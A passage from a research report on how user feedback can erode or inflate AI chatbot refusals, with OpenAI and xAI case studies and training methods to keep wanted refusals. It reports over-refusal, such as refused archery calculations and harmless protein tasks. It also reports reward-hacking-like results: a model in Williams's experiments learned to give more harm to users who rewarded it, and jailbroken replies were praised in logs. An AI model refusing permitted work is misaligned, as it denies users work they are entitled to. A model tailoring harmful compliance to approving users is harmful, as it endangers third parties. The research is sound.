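The clearest case of complaints leading to fewer refusals is OpenAI's update to ChatGPT's most-used model, announced in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026). OpenAI had heard that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it should be able to answer safely, or sounded preachy. OpenAI promised that the new model would refuse such questions much less often and moralize less before answering.

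OpenAI illustrates the change with a request for help calculating trajectories for long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant explained the physics but declined to do calculations for hitting a real target because they might make a weapon more effective. GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow, the arrow and the distance, and began the math. This change corrects an over-refusal, since archery is a lawful sport and OpenAI presents the GPT-5.2 reply as a flaw. An ordinary user with no interest in permissive chatbots could easily have complained about that reply.

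This case belongs to the second route, because complaints influenced what OpenAI wanted from the new model. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also used ratings of refusals as a reward in training.

Reducing over-refusal could also have made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, allows a partial check. OpenAI tested the model on difficult conversations, drawn from real use, that earlier models had often handled badly. The scores are the share of replies that contained nothing its policies forbid:

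| Type of content | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 65.6% | 83.2% | 92.1% |
| Violent illicit behavior | 96.2% | 96.5% | 92.6% |
| Sexual content | 93.0% | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Self-harm | 87.4% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Hate | 95.9% | 85.1% | 86.8% |
| Graphic violence | 88.9% | 85.2% | 78.1% |

A refusal always passes this test, so the scores measure harmful compliance and not over-refusal. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, the failure rate for sexual content rose from 7.4 to 13.4 percent. The rate for nonviolent illicit behavior, which presumably includes forging a signature, fell from 16.8 to 7.9 percent. OpenAI says the drops for violent illicit behavior and graphic violence could be due to chance.

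The model therefore became less strict about some forbidden content but stricter about nonviolent crime, which a general loss of refusals would not easily explain. OpenAI treats the sexual-content result as a regression rather than a new policy, and it relied on safeguards outside the model to limit the effect. It doesn't give a cause, so the drop can't be attributed to either route.

### Later models

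A single release could be a fluke. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, gives scores for six ChatGPT models on one set of tests. "May" and "June" are updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol and Luna are two versions of GPT-5.6:

| Type of content | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May | June | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 88.8% | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
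| Sexual, involving minors | 87.2% | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 93.4% | 95.7% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Gore | 81.2% | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% | 86.5% |

The score for nonviolent illicit behavior improved through most of the series, and the sexual-content score went down, up and down again. If user feedback had steadily weakened refusals, these scores should have fallen from one model to the next. The series covers only a few months, so it can't rule out a slow drift over years.

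The biggest improvement on sexual content came with the May update, when the failure rate fell from 16.4 to 1.1 percent. OpenAI's release notes said the update improved style and quality, with fewer long or bullet-heavy responses, but did not mention this large change in what the model was willing to write. The cause could have been new safety data, a side effect of other training, or something else.

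The first two rows of the table are closely correlated. When a model became more willing to produce forbidden sexual content in general, it also became more willing to produce sexual content involving minors. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor on both but better on nonviolent crime. This suggests that weaker refusals for one kind of sexual content may extend to another without extending to fraud or forgery. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are just six models and the tests may contain similar conversations.

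OpenAI warns that these tests don't reflect average use and that scores from different reports are usually not comparable. A low score can also come from a flaw in the test. In its safety report for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found that a poor result on hate came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translation.

A product can also stay strict when its model becomes more permissive. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on sexual content than the June model, so OpenAI added a safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotica from reaching users. The romance writer might not receive an explicit scene even if the model wrote one.

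### An outside measurement

OpenAI chose the tests described above and ran them itself. AI Watchman, the auditing system built by Dai and colleagues, provides an independent check. It prompts models to repeat passages from Wikipedia on 421 social and political topics and records which requests they refuse. It repeats the requests regularly, so it can detect changes that companies don't announce.

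An audit tested whether models would repeat passages of neutral encyclopedia text. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent, depending on the model. GPT-5 refused less than the older GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, which fits OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 would refuse fewer requests. Refusing to repeat such text is usually over-refusal, so the audit suggests that over-refusal fell between the two models. It can't show whether GPT-5 was more willing to write erotica or help with crimes.

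AI Watchman also detected increases in refusals. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 started refusing passages about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send abortion drugs by mail. Dai and colleagues treat the timing as a reason to investigate, not proof of a cause. Nothing in their data links either change to user feedback.

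Governments can also push companies toward fewer refusals. In July 2025, the Trump administration announced that federal agencies should buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". A company that wanted those contracts might cut refusals on political topics even if none of its users had complained.

### OpenAI's plan for adult content

OpenAI's plan to allow erotica is a better test of what users who want a more permissive chatbot can achieve. Requests for a "grown-up mode" came after OpenAI published the first version of its rules in May 2024, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, a discussion on the company's forum. When OpenAI revised the rules in February 2025, Joanne Jang, who worked on model behavior there, conceded that no single set of standards would please everyone, according to The Decoder.

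Some users also made commercial arguments. *Enable Age-Appropriate Erotic Content*, a petition on the same forum, proposed a paid adult tier that would use card payments to verify age and bring in revenue. It pointed out that Grok already had a "love companion".

OpenAI's management knew that sexual content had commercial appeal. According to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*, chief executive Sam Altman was asked in August 2025 for a decision that had been good for the world but bad for winning the AI race. He said that some things the company could do would "juice growth", then replied that OpenAI hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, arguing that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". 404 Media regards the announcement as a grab for cash. Whichever motive mattered more, managers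 chose this change deliberately, and it was not a gradual effect of ratings on the model.

The change never reached users. OpenAI first planned to release it in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In March, Android Authority reported that OpenAI had delayed it again to make room for more urgent work, and had then confirmed that the project was on hold indefinitely. OpenAI said it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September, the project still had no release date, according to A Crítica.

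The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, describes several objections to erotica in ChatGPT. Some employees doubted that it fit the company's mission. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths. Some investors thought the plan would earn too little to justify the risk to the company's reputation. According to The Next Web, this last objection may have been decisive.

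Age checks were another obstacle. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's system mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so at that rate about 12 million could have passed as adults.

The engineers also struggled to get models to write lawful sexual scenes reliably without producing forbidden ones. When they trained models on data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were difficult to filter out. This is a reported example of the spillover problem at a major company, although the source was explicit training data, not user ratings. If the data contained such scenes, the models may simply have imitated them.

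Users' requests helped put erotica on OpenAI's agenda, but they weren't enough to get it into ChatGPT, so the case supports the second route only up to the announcement.

### Grok and the pressure to tighten rules

xAI was more permissive. Grok already had its sexualized companion when OpenAI announced its plan, but it is unclear whether user feedback led xAI to create it. The company could have been responding to its users, trying to stand out from stricter rivals, or following its owner Elon Musk's own preferences. Its decision therefore can't be assigned to either route.

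The reasons for xAI's later retreat are clearer. TechSpot reports that users flooded the social network X with images of people, some of them minors, whom Grok had digitally undressed. xAI faced threats of legal action and bans in some regions, and had to change the product. Demand for the images was obviously high, but because they showed real people, the episode is a poor guide to how regulators would treat erotic fiction about invented adults.

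The scandal may have made other companies more cautious. TechSpot says it gives OpenAI's investors good reason to worry about adult content. The site also describes OpenAI as shifting from "side quests" to products for businesses, which may see little benefit in a chatbot that writes erotica.

OpenAI acted on complaints about unnecessary refusals but not on requests for erotica, possibly because the risks differ. Answering questions about topics such as archery pleases users and carries little risk of lawsuits, bans or investor concern, while sexual content raises problems with age checks, emotional dependence and images of real people.

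OpenAI has tightened its rules for teenagers. The August safety report describes extra training to stop the model from role-playing romance with users who appear to be under 18. On August 18, 2026, the company launched a teen version of ChatGPT with stricter limits on sexual content, violence and self-harm. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) takes the launch as proof that OpenAI could make the adult version less harmful but chooses not to. That argument is weaker for love scenes, because a rule about them can reasonably depend on the user's age.

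However, stricter rules don't guarantee stricter behavior. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that Common Sense Media tested the teen version of ChatGPT and found that the promised protections weren't working as described. A teenager may therefore still get the chatbot to do things the company has decided not to allow.

OpenAI has also made refusals depend on signs of risk other than age. It trained its later model GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests that could serve both good and bad purposes when the user has been flagged as potentially high risk. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model did the opposite, learning to recognize the users who rewarded harm and giving them more of it. OpenAI also reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

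## How can a developer use the feedback and keep the refusals it wants?

A developer can train on users' feedback and keep its refusals if it uses something other than that feedback to score whether a reply is allowed. Cleaning the data before training helps but tends to replace one kind of error with another, and testing after training can only show that refusals have already been lost. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with paid raters or AI judges, so it is uncertain how well these methods would work on votes from permissiveness-seeking users.

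### Relabeling or removing feedback on refusals

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on implicit feedback from WildChat. A language model sorted users' follow-up messages by how satisfied they sounded, and the researchers dropped those that expressed no clear view, leaving about 186,000 labeled replies. Some users had complained after the chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request, so the researchers used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to find these complaints and correct their labels. It changed about 572 labels, or 0.3 percent of the data.

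They then tested how often the smaller of their two reward models gave the better of two replies the higher score:

| Complaints about correct refusals | Sensitive request: prefers the refusal | Ordinary request: prefers the helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Relabeled | 90.4% | 72.0% |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so without the correction the reward model had learned to prefer the reply that should have lost. This is some of the most direct evidence that users' complaints can turn a reward model against correct refusals. But with the correction, the reward model ranked the helpful answer lower for more than a quarter of ordinary requests, so a chatbot trained on it might over-refuse. Peng and colleagues trained a chatbot with their reward model, but they tested it on mathematics, instruction following and writing, not on refusals.

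A developer could instead discard every conversation that a classifier flags. Studies have reached different results on how much harm a little unsafe data does. In *DATE-LM* (2025), adding a small share of unsafe examples to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its rate of unsafe replies from 62 to 86 percent on one test, but only from 56 to 60 percent on another. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (2025) added 1,000 unsafe texts to the material it uses to build preference data, and safety fell only slightly. The second method doesn't train the model to imitate the texts directly, which may explain the difference.

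Discarding flagged conversations also removes the complaints a developer most needs to hear, such as those about refused archery calculations. It still leaves borderline cases in the data, and these were enough to make the model harmful in experiments by Williams and colleagues. A developer loses less information by labeling usefulness and permissibility separately. The user's rating serves as evidence of whether the reply was useful, and a trained rater or another model judges whether it was allowed. Liu and colleagues reproduce a logged conversation in which a user praises the model for jailbroken replies. With separate labels, that conversation would count as useful but forbidden.

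### Choosing whose votes count

Choosing a filter means deciding whose preferences should shape the model. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the filter treats that as a personal taste and leaves it out of general training. It could treat the romance writer's request for a more explicit scene the same way. Jin and colleagues kept only English prompts from users with at least three conversations, because they needed enough text to summarize each person's tastes. Their rule favors regular users over people who tried the chatbot once.

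A vote cap limits how many of one person's votes enter training. In the invented example about dark jokes, compliance started at 20 percent, and heavy voters pushed it up to 47. If everyone else still voted once, a cap of four votes would have raised compliance only to 27 percent, a cap of two would have left it at 20, and a cap of one would have lowered it to 15.

The closest evidence for capping each user's votes comes from Peng and colleagues, who built pairs of equally large datasets, one with ten times as many users as the other. At every dataset size, the reward models trained on more users did better. They varied the number of users but didn't cap anyone's votes, and they don't report this result for refusals alone.

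Caps fail when a product can't tell people apart, since one person can open several accounts. They also don't help if permissiveness-seeking users are the only ones who vote on a kind of request, or if ordinary users dislike the refusal too.

Reweighting changes how much each vote counts. Each group's weight is its share of the population the developer wants to serve, divided by its share of the votes. If permissiveness-seeking users are 20 percent of that population but cast 80 percent of the votes, each of their votes gets a weight of 0.25 and everyone else's gets 4. The result is again 15 percent compliance, but the estimate is less precise. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 votes weighted this way give only as much precision as about 310 equally weighted ones.

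Choosing which population the weights should represent is harder. Giving equal weight to every user, every paying customer or every member of the public would produce three different models. A developer that wanted WildChat to resemble the logs of Microsoft's Copilot would count each creative-writing conversation as about a sixth of a conversation, based on Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison of each product's least active users. That would reduce the influence of a few prolific role-players, but also that of every novelist. Weighting also can't add the views of people who left before voting, or of third parties such as the doctor whose signature somebody wants to forge.

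### Adding written rules to the reward

Rule-based rewards put the developer's policy into training without asking users to judge it. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI researchers built them. For each kind of sensitive request, a policy names the right response, which may be to comply, to refuse briefly, or to refuse with sympathy if the user mentions self-harm. A grader model then estimates how likely it is that simple statements about the reply are true, for example that it apologizes, criticizes the user or complies. The total reward is

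R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where R_helpful is the score from an ordinary reward model, each φ is a feature such as one of the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight. The researchers fit the weights to synthetic replies of known quality, aiming for a total that puts the better reply at least one point ahead.

Suppose, as before, that user votes put refusing to forge a signature 1.9 points below forging it. The rules must then favor the refusal by 2.9 points. If the next round of votes widens the gap to 3 points and the developer keeps the old weights, forging scores higher again. A developer would therefore have to refit the weights whenever it retrains the reward model on new votes.

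Mu and colleagues compared three large models. Researchers on the team judged the replies for the first two columns without knowing which model had written them. An automatic grader using the same kind of rules judged the replies for the last column, which covers 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat.

| Training data | Replies with no forbidden content | Allowed requests not refused | Safe replies to unsafe WildChat prompts |
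|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Plus human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The F1 score, which combines the first two columns, was 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human safety ratings. With the rules, the model was slightly less safe but avoided most of the over-refusal. The first model trained on the human ratings refused every allowed request in the test, because the raters had supplied too few examples of needless refusals with low scores.

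The method depends on a good grader. The largest grader judged 94 percent of the statements correctly and the smallest 44 percent, and smaller graders led to more over-refusal. Rules can also improve how refusals are worded without changing what the model refuses. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li and colleagues found that most of the models they tested blame the user when they refuse, so a rule against blaming the user might reduce the votes against refusals.

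Constitution-based feedback replaces the detailed rules with general principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an AI judge compares replies according to written principles, and its choices become training data for the reward model. This takes much less human labeling. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. A constitution could say that lawful erotica between adults is acceptable, but if it doesn't, the judgment depends on the judge's training. Because AI judges have rated refusals more favorably than users do, a chatbot trained this way could end up stricter than the developer intended.

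### Setting a limit on harm

With a fixed weight on safety, strong enough feedback can eventually outweigh it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, let the weight adjust itself. Paid workers judged separately which reply was more helpful, which was more harmful, and whether each was safe. The researchers fitted a reward model to the first set of judgments and a cost model to the others. A positive cost means that a reply is harmful and a negative cost that it is safe. Training then solves

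maximize J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ 0,

where θ stands for the chatbot's parameters, J_R is its average reward, and J_C is its average cost plus a constant that sets how strict the limit is. The researchers turn this into a single problem with a multiplier λ:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R(θ) + λ J_C(θ).

Training alternates between updating the chatbot and updating the multiplier, λ. While the average cost is above the limit, λ grows and harm is penalized more heavily. Once the cost is within the limit, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more.

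In the forgery example, complying earns 1.9 points more reward than refusing, and the cost is 1 for complying and −1 for refusing. The chatbot therefore does better by refusing when λ is above 0.95. If new votes raise the lead for complying to 4 points, λ has to exceed 2. A developer who had fixed the weight at 1 would lose the refusal, whereas the adjustable multiplier would keep rising as long as forgeries kept the average cost above the limit.

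Three rounds of this training cut harmful replies from 53.08 to 2.45 percent on a test made largely of risky prompts, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, had little safety training and so had a lot of room to improve, and the researchers added new attack prompts between rounds. Dai, Pan and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and safety as well. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the raters more consistent. They agreed 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave one overall preference.

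A developer could adapt the method by letting users supply the reward and trained raters the cost. The raters could then give love scenes between adults a low cost, so that users' votes would decide how the chatbot handled them, and keep the cost of forgery high. In the experiment, however, paid workers supplied both the reward and the cost.

The limit's main weakness is that it applies to the average. Nine very safe replies with a cost score of −1 and one dangerous reply with a score of 5 average −0.4, which passes. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and found that models within the average limit still often gave unsafe replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the finished model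 meets even the average limit, and proposes a version with a probabilistic guarantee. The method also takes a lot of computation because it requires training three models, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining the chatbot by applying the trade-off while the chatbot writes.

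### Rewarding the most helpful reply that is allowed

OpenAI's safe-completion training multiplies the two scores instead of adding them. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, define the reward as

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A serious violation has a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however much the user would like it. A reply can count as helpful either by doing the task or by explaining the refusal and offering a useful alternative. With invented scores, forging the signature earns 1 × 0 = 0, a flat refusal earns 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal that explains how to get a signed form from the doctor's office earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

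This would fail if the helpfulness score came only from people who wanted the forgery. They might give every refusal a 0. Then forging and refusing would both earn zero reward, and training would not favor refusing. User feedback could also make a model more permissive on borderline requests, because a reply with a minor violation, scored 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, earns more reward than a fully safe reply scored 0.7 for helpfulness.

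To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in whether their safety training taught them to comply or refuse, or to use safe completion. The researchers compared them on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT and had an AI model grade the replies. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behavior, though the researchers think the extra failures were less severe. Its safe replies to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

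Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior:

| Comparison | Safe replies | More helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Similar models: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Similar models: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completion) | 90% | 56% |

The second pair is weaker evidence because GPT-5 Thinking differs from o3 in many other ways. The first pair suggests that a model can give users more of what they want without releasing more forbidden material. This should reduce the pressure against refusals, since people penalize a bare refusal more than one that offers something useful. But users may not notice that the model has withheld anything. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to avoid this by keeping the refusal and adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

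Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, reward a model's written reasoning differently from the answer that follows it. On harmful requests, they reward the reasoning for exploring harmful possibilities, up to a limit, and the answer for being safe. On harmless requests, they reward helpfulness. They argue that working through the harmful reading of a request helps the model tell whether the request is really harmful.

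Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety under attack and compliance with harmless requests. A version rewarded only for its final answer scored 0.892. When the researchers applied the combined reward to the whole text, the reasoning became more and more harmful and the answers to harmless requests got worse. The final model averages the weights of four training runs because results varied between runs. The study didn't use feedback from users. A company that showed people the model's reasoning would also show them harmful text.

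The combined measure is the quadratic mean of the two scores (the square root of the average of their squares), which can hide an imbalance between them. A model that scores 93 percent on both parts gets 0.93, but so does one that is perfectly safe and complies with only 85 percent of harmless requests, or one with those two scores swapped.

### Testing both kinds of error after every retraining

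A paired test keeps the two errors apart. The developer assembles one set of requests that the model should answer and another that it should refuse, then runs both on every retrained model. Here is an invented test with 900 allowed and 100 forbidden requests:

| Model | Refuses allowed requests | Refuses forbidden requests | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 (10%) | 95 (95%) | 18.5% |
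| New model A | 45 (5%) | 80 (80%) | 12.5% |
| New model B | 27 (3%) | 98 (98%) | 12.5% |

Both new models refuse less overall. Model B has reduced over-refusal, but Model A complies with four times as many forbidden requests as the old model. A developer with only the last column might conclude that both changes were improvements.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ mainly in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous organism, or one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. They gave all 141 prompts to 19 models in May 2026, five times each. The last column below shows the refusal rate for the most tightly controlled targets minus the rate for harmless ones, so 1 would mean perfect discrimination and 0 would mean none.

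| Model | Harmless target | Most dangerous target | All prompts | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.671 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |

Kimi refused the most and barely distinguished dangerous work from harmless work. Grok refused half as often and distinguished them best of all 19 models. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose by 16 points. This added little safety, because Opus 4.5 already refused every prompt about the most dangerous targets and nearly all the new refusals concerned harmless proteins.

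The ranking also depends on which prompts belong in the second set. Many of the prompts about dangerous targets describe legitimate research, so refusing them isn't always right. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with a plainly harmful purpose. Gemini refused 96 percent of these requests, and its discrimination score rises to 0.922 when they are used instead of the prompts about dangerous targets. Counting refusals also misses partial help. Gemini partly complied with 64 percent of the prompts about the most dangerous targets, usually with some hedging. A developer should therefore test lawful fiction, insults, borderline information and plainly harmful tasks separately, and grade each reply by the help it provides.

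A developer needs a large test to detect a small drop in refusals. If a model complies with 1 percent of forgery requests and retraining raises that to 3.5 percent, testing the original and retrained models on about 550 requests each gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Detecting a rise to 1.4 percent with the same probability would take more than 11,000 requests each. The test should also include user histories like those of people who reward compliance, because the model that Williams and colleagues trained misbehaved mainly with such users.

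### Giving adults a separate setting or model

Some disagreements about refusals are about what different people should be able to get. A company can offer adults a setting that permits explicit fiction, or train a separate model for it. The romance writer then gets her scene, and the general model's rules stay the same. The company can also keep her votes out of the general model's training data so that they can't weaken its other refusals. A setting costs less, but one model then has to learn both policies and apply the right one. With a separate model, permissiveness is less likely to spread to the general one, but the company has to do a second round of training and testing.

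Either design needs an age check, and age checks make mistakes. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system mistook 12 percent of minors for adults. Suppose a check with that error rate also wrongly rejects 5 percent of adults (an invented figure). If 1,000 people ask for the adult setting and 100 of them are minors, the check admits 12 minors and turns away 45 adults. A stricter check would admit fewer minors but reject more adults, who would then have to prove their age with an identity document. Some would rather use a less careful competitor than link their name to an erotic chatbot.

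The adult model would also receive feedback from an even more selected group, because nearly everyone who votes there has chosen a product that refuses less. In the dark-joke example, votes from such users alone raised compliance to 69 percent. The company may want that for love scenes, but the adult model must still refuse sexual material about minors and deepfakes of real people, and few cautious users would be there to vote for those refusals. Models that OpenAI trained on sexual material also produced forbidden scenes. The adult model therefore needs the stronger protection of the two, with its own cost labels, a fixed reference model and a large test of forbidden sexual requests.

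The developer would also lose useful feedback about the general model. If most people who write romance or dark fiction move to the adult product, few will be left to complain when the general model starts refusing to write a kiss.
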